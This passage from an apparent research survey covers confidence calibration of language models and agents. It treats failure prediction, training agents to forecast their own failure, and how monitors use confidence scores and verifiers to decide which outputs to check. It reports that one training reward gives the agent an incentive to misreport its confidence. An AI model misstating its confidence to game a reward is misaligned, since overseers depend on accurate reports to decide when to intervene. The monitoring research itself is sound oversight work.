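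Overconfidence still matters when choosing a cut-off for predicting failure. A rule that predicted failure when final confidence was below 80% was right 95% of the time but caught only 46% of the failures, because the other failing runs ended with confidence of 80% or higher. Raising the cut-off to 90% caught 76%. Recalibration can make the cut-off easier to interpret, because final confidence already ranks the runs by how likely they are to succeed.

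The contrast with Kaddour's coding agents is harder to explain. Three of Li's models also worked on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end, so coding itself is not the reason. Li and colleagues think early confidence is more informative on these tasks because changes to files persist, so agents switch direction less. One difference that likely matters is that Li's agents ran commands and saw the results, while Kaddour's reviewers could not run the tests. But the tasks and models also differed, and neither study varied access to results by itself.

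The newest commercial agents in these tests are GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which are older than the strongest agents of late 2026. If the newer agents solve more tasks, their overconfidence will shrink even if their confidence estimates don't improve, as partly happened on Humanity's Last Exam. The results above don't show whether the newer agents' confidence also separates failures from successes better.

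### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

The reviewers in Kaddour's test had to judge from what they read. Zhang and colleagues instead use numbers that the agent produces anyway, in a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC):

1. Run the agent on a set of tasks and record the probability it gave to each token it wrote, at every step.
2. Summarise each run in 48 features. They describe how token probabilities change from step to step, how unstable they are within a step, what they look like at the first and last steps, and how long the run is.
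3. Label each run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. A penalty keeps the weights small, and one version sets many of them to zero.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula on 165 to 500 labelled runs per benchmark. Another language model labelled the runs by comparing the agent's answers with the answer key, and it agreed with human experts on 90 to 95% of a sample. A simple formula is better suited to so few labelled runs, and on one set of factual questions it beat neural networks that used the whole sequence of probabilities. Once fitted, the formula takes less than a millisecond on a new task.

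The table compares the version with fewer features to the agent's stated confidence and to the average token probability of the last step after temperature scaling. The first row is for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, last step | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, last step | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
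| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

The large fall in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam overstates the benefit of the extra features. Temperature scaling of a single probability can only pull it towards 50%, so it cannot produce the low confidence appropriate for an agent that nearly always fails. Logistic regression can, because it also adds a constant. Platt scaling adds one too, so it would have been a fairer baseline. The ranking on this exam improved only slightly, and the gains on the other two sets are better evidence that the extra features help.

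Zhang and colleagues also fitted the formula on one benchmark and applied it to another without new labels.

| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE, fitted on the test benchmark | ECE, transferred | AUROC, fitted on the test benchmark | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
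| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

In the last row, the transferred formula ranked the runs as well as one fitted on the exam itself, but its probabilities were off by 0.50 on average. A small labelled sample would probably correct most of that error. When transferred between the factual questions and GPQA, the formula also ranked the runs less well, which rescaling cannot fix.

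A version fitted on seven benchmarks together was better calibrated on a new kind of task, the 165 assistant tasks in GAIA, which require planning and several tools. Its ECE there was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a formula fitted on GAIA's own runs. But its AUROC was lower, at 0.647 against 0.686, and its Brier score of 0.245 was hardly better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

HTC needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The models in these tests, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, are also older than those in Kaddour's test.

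### Training an agent on the outcomes of its own tasks

The alternative is to train the agent itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applies the idea behind RLCR, a reward based on the Brier score, to whole tasks. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, works in text simulations where a program decides whether it has succeeded, so nobody has to label anything. In ALFWorld it does household chores, in TextWorld it plays text adventures and in WebShop it buys products. Training in the live simulation works as follows:

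1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At every step it writes an action and its confidence $c$ that the attempt will succeed in the end.
2. Each attempt succeeds ($Y = 1$) or fails ($Y = 0$), and every step in it receives that label.
3. Each step earns a reward for its confidence. Apart from a small bonus for the right format, one version of the reward is

$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2+0.4\,c(1-c)$$

4. Training makes a step more likely if its attempt did better than the average of the six, if its reward was above the group's average, or both. With $\bar Y$ and $\bar r$ for those averages, the step's score is

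$$A=(Y-\bar Y)+(r-\bar r)$$

The last term of the reward keeps the agent from stating only 0% or 100%, but it also gives the agent a reason to misreport its confidence. An agent whose chance of success is $p$ maximizes its expected reward by stating $(p+0.2)/1.4$, so an agent with a 5% chance should say about 18%. The two versions of the training that used this term had an ECE of about 0.115 on ALFWorld. Two others, which instead rewarded confidence for differing from the group's average, had an ECE of about 0.054. The untrained agent's ECE was 0.419.

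Much of this improvement comes from the agent learning that it usually fails, as Hathidara points out. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so always stating 5.7% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. The first three steps of each attempt are a better test because the success rate there was 20%. AUROC on those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the 10% of steps with the highest confidence led to success 56 to 66% of the time, up from 49%. The training did not reduce the agent's success rate.

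Early steps are also a fairer test because a step's position in the run itself helps predict the outcome. In recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step's number and the length of the output had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. On ALFWorld and TextWorld, that was higher than the AUROC of the trained agent's own confidence.

Hathidara then separately measured two abilities that an ordinary AUROC combines: recognising which tasks the agent will fail, and recognising which attempts at the same task will fail. On ALFWorld, the gain from training came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. For attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, measured on at most 20 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts. On TextWorld, however, training raised the AUROC for attempts at the same task by 0.07 in the first three steps.

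If an agent's confidence reflects only how hard the task is, a rule that restarts the agent when its confidence is low will keep restarting tasks that the agent fails every time. Hathidara trained a separate model for each simulation, so the results do not show whether the skill transfers between them. On ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter version improved less, with AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.73.

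## How people and automatic checks use a model's confidence

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted calibrated models so that monitors would know when to trust a system and when to override it. The choice becomes a simple calculation once the monitor can put a price on both kinds of mistake. Suppose that checking an answer costs $c$, that a check finds and corrects any error, and that an error nobody catches costs $L$. If an answer is right with probability $p$, accepting it unchecked has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. Checking is therefore cheaper whenever

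$$p < 1-\frac{c}{L}$$

With $c = 1$ and $L = 10$, the monitor should check every answer with less than 90% confidence. If an error costs 100 times as much as a check, the threshold rises to 99%.

### What miscalibration costs

Suppose checking an answer costs $c = 1$ and accepting a wrong one loses $L = 10$. A model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets 75 of them right. The monitor accepts them all, because 95% confidence implies five errors and a loss of about 50. The 25 actual errors lose 250, while checking every answer would have cost 100. The table gives this case and three others with the same $c$ and $L$.

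| Stated confidence | Share right | What the monitor does | Cost | Cost with accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | accepts all 100 | 250 | 100 |
| 80% | 95% | checks all 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 99% | 92% | accepts all 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 60% | 30% | checks all 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last row has the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, but this gap does no harm because the monitor would check these answers anyway. Miscalibration does harm only when it moves an answer across the threshold, whereas ECE counts every gap the same way.

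Overconfidence also does more harm than underconfidence when errors are serious. An unnecessary check adds an avoidable loss of at most $c$, which is 1 here, while accepting an answer that is certainly wrong adds $L - c$, which is 9.

Real checks miss some errors, and if a check finds only a share $d$ of the errors, the threshold becomes $1 - c/(dL)$. When $c/L = 0.1$, a reviewer who finds half of the errors should check only answers below 80% confidence, and one who finds fewer than one in ten should check none.

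### What people infer from an explanation

The monitor in this calculation receives a number, but most users of a chat model get only text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely readers' confidence in a model's answers matches the model's own confidence. The study used 350 MMLU questions each for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, and 336 trivia questions for a version of GPT-4o. It calculated the model's confidence from token probabilities, including P(True) for the trivia. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

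In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths that the researchers had prompted the model to start with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The last column of each group in the table shows how people did when the wording matched the model's confidence.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, people, default text | ECE, people, matched wording | AUROC, model | AUROC, people, default text | AUROC, people, matched wording |
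|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording to the model's confidence recovered roughly a third to two thirds of the lost AUROC.

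No participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues assigned the wording independently of the model's confidence, then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best result on those same ratings, which makes the matched columns look better. For GPT-3.5, ECE averaged 0.203 and AUROC averaged 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried, which is a smaller gain.

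Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for a bare sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they kept the model's. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matched wording did not improve these decisions. People could tell which answers were doubtful but had no better answers of their own, so in the terms above their $d$ was zero or worse. Knowing when to override the model only helps someone who can find the right answer, for instance by looking it up, as the readers of hedged replies did in Zhou and colleagues' game.

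Both experiments used quiz questions, and Steyvers and colleagues paid participants the same fee regardless of how well they judged. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about what a doctor or a software reviewer would do with a confidence score at work.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

People can also use the threshold rule to grade a model. In units of the cost of a check, accepting a right answer without checking it saves 1, and accepting a wrong one loses $L/c - 1$. Since the threshold is $t = 1 - c/L$, that loss equals $t/(1-t)$, the same penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks.

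Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, built the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) on this bet. In their version the alternative to answering is to abstain, which earns 0. They average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, each equally likely. A model that states confidence $s$ answers at every threshold up to $s$, so a right answer earns

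$$\int_0^s 1\,dt = s$$

and a wrong one earns

$$\int_0^s -\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s+\ln(1-s)$$

A wrong answer gets a BAS of −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score at stated confidence $s$ is $s+(1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest at $s = p$, so BAS is a proper scoring rule. Unlike the log loss, it penalizes only overconfidence severely. A right answer stated at 1% confidence scores 0.99 below the best possible score, while the loss for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

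Wu and colleagues tested twelve models of the 2024–25 generation on SimpleQA, on medical exam questions (MedQA) and on 60 AIME problems. The table shows five of the models. It lists each model's score beside the score it would have got by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Model | SimpleQA | Constant | MedQA | Constant | AIME | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
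| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.48 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Grok-3 | −0.90 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | −1.30 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −5.06 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.55 | −3.81 | 0.00 |

All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so acting on their stated confidence was worse than ignoring every answer. The good scores on MedQA come mostly from accuracy, since a constant confidence does nearly as well. Only the two reasoning models at the top gained much from their stated confidence, and only on mathematics.

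BAS can differ widely between models with similar ECE. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 had an ECE of 0.681 and Mistral's medium-sized model 0.688, and the two ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

Two simple fixes helped. Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and using the most probable, raised Llama's score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25 and left accuracy about the same. Recalibrating on labelled answers, by mapping each stated confidence to the success rate observed around that value, raised the score to 0.02 and cut ECE from 0.681 to 0.015. The recalibrated confidence was well calibrated but almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The constant confidence also scores 0.02, while a model with Llama's 19% accuracy that could pick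 out its own right answers would score 0.19.

The size of a negative BAS needs careful interpretation because it depends on where confidence is capped. A wrong answer at 100% confidence scores minus infinity, so anyone computing BAS has to set a cap below that. The same answer scores −3.6 with a cap at 99% and −8.2 with a cap at 99.99%. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies BAS to agents, attributes the large negative scores of stated and sampled confidence to the steep penalty near 100%, since both were near their maximum on runs that failed.

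### A cut-off with a guarantee

Developers with labelled examples can also set a monitor's cut-off directly, without using probabilities. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on outputs that arrive step by step. After each step, a second model called a verifier scores how likely the output is to be correct or harmless. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed cut-off $\lambda$.

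To choose $\lambda$, they take $n$ outputs known to be correct and count the share $\hat R(\lambda)$ that would have set off a false alarm. They then pick the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the false-alarm rate the user will tolerate. With 199 correct outputs and a limit of 5%, the cut-off may flag at most 9 of them, since (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. With fewer than 19, no cut-off that ever raises an alarm can meet the limit. On new data the false-alarm rate is then at most $\epsilon$, on average over the labelled sets one might have drawn. A stricter version keeps the rate below $\epsilon$ for all but a chosen small fraction of those sets, at the price of a more cautious cut-off.

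The verifier doesn't need to be calibrated for this to work. The monitor only needs a score that ranks outputs well and a labelled sample for setting the cut-off. If every score were squared, the cut-off would change to match, and the same outputs would raise the alarm.

The same procedure can instead limit missed errors, the share of wrong outputs that raise no alarm. The number of errors a user receives still depends on how often the model is wrong. In the mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%, so a 10% limit on missed errors would let through about one wrong solution per 100 problems from Claude and about seven from Mistral.

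The false-alarm rates stayed within their limits in nearly all the tests. The simple cut-off caught errors about halfway through the solution, while more elaborate statistical monitors caught somewhat more errors on mathematics but caught them later. How many errors each method caught depended on the verifier. With false alarms limited to about 30%, a verifier trained on mathematics caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while the model's own token probabilities caught about half. On harmful conversations, a verifier trained for that data caught nearly all of them, and a general-purpose one caught less than 80%.

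Schirmer and colleagues note that the monitor is only as good as its verifier, and that using one cut-off for all steps ignores any drift in the scores as an output gets longer. A more serious limit is that the guarantee assumes the labelled outputs resemble those met in use, so it no longer holds under distribution shift. Setting a low limit on missed errors also caused many false alarms, especially for the stronger model. In their 2021 list, Hendrycks and colleagues had called for anomaly detectors with few false alarms, to prevent alarm fatigue among operators.

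### What outsiders can read

Steyvers and colleagues could match wording to confidence because the companies let them read token probabilities. Access is narrower for current commercial reasoning models. An August 2025 copy of Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models lists token probabilities as unsupported. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message with the same restriction. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer gets token probabilities by turning reasoning off, but loses them when requesting output in a fixed format.

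In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who lost token probabilities when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini asks for another way to score confidence. The thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that requests for token probabilities from the previews of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked and then began to fail. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Forum posts can go out of date within weeks, so it is safer to test the exact model before relying on its token probabilities.

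Companies have also restricted access to the chain of thought. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and the newest models omit it unless the developer asks for it. A request to include the reasoning in the answer may be refused. Google's *Gemini が考えています* ("Gemini is thinking") describes an encrypted record of the reasoning with an optional summary that can be empty, and OpenAI's API reference also offers a summary.

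An outside monitor therefore cannot run P(True), a probe or a trace-reading classifier on these models. It can still ask for a stated confidence, sample several answers, or have a verifier score the returned text.

A model's stated confidence is easy to obtain, but it may reflect the model's decision to answer or abstain more than the correctness of its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how strongly confidence varies with each. For the confidence GPT-4o stated on SimpleQA, the effect size was 0.170 for the decision and 0.005 for correctness, on a scale where 1 would mean that the factor explained all the remaining variation. A signal based on token probabilities followed correctness more closely for Gemma 4 without reasoning, an open model (0.076, against 0.022 for the decision), but followed the decision more closely for Gemma 3.

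### Which properties a monitor needs

Even if a model has perfect calibration, a good Brier score and a good AUROC, its confidence may not save a monitor any work. For example, two models could each give 100 answers and get 70 right. Model A gives 100% confidence to 40 answers, all of them right, and 50% to the other 60, half of them right. Model B gives 87.5% to 80 answers, of which 70 are right, and 0% to the other 20, all wrong. The costs again assume $c = 1$.

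| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | BAS | Cost if $L = 10$ | Cost if $L = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.150 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.088 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 100 | 40 |

Model B does better on the Brier score and AUROC, and the two models have the same BAS. But when an error counts ten times as much as a check, the monitor has to check all of model B's answers, because no group of them is right 90% of the time. It can accept 40 of model A's answers without checking. When errors count for little, model B is more useful, because only model B's confidence identifies answers not worth accepting.

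Where errors are serious, a model's confidence is most useful when a sizeable group of its high-confidence answers are right more often than the threshold requires. Calibration near the threshold matters less, because a monitor with some labelled answers from its own task can correct the confidence scores or set its own cut-off. Calibration far from the threshold hardly matters.

Published evaluations rarely measure the first property. Most report ECE, some add AUROC or the Brier score, and the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam gives only accuracy and a calibration error. Readers can't work out from these metrics how many answers could safely go unchecked. Li and colleagues came closer for search agents by reporting the share of failures that each confidence cut-off catches. A more useful table would compare, for several ratios of $L$ to $c$, the cost of following the model's confidence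 with the costs of accepting everything and of checking everything. Wu and colleagues define the utility at each threshold, which such a table needs, but then average it over the thresholds.
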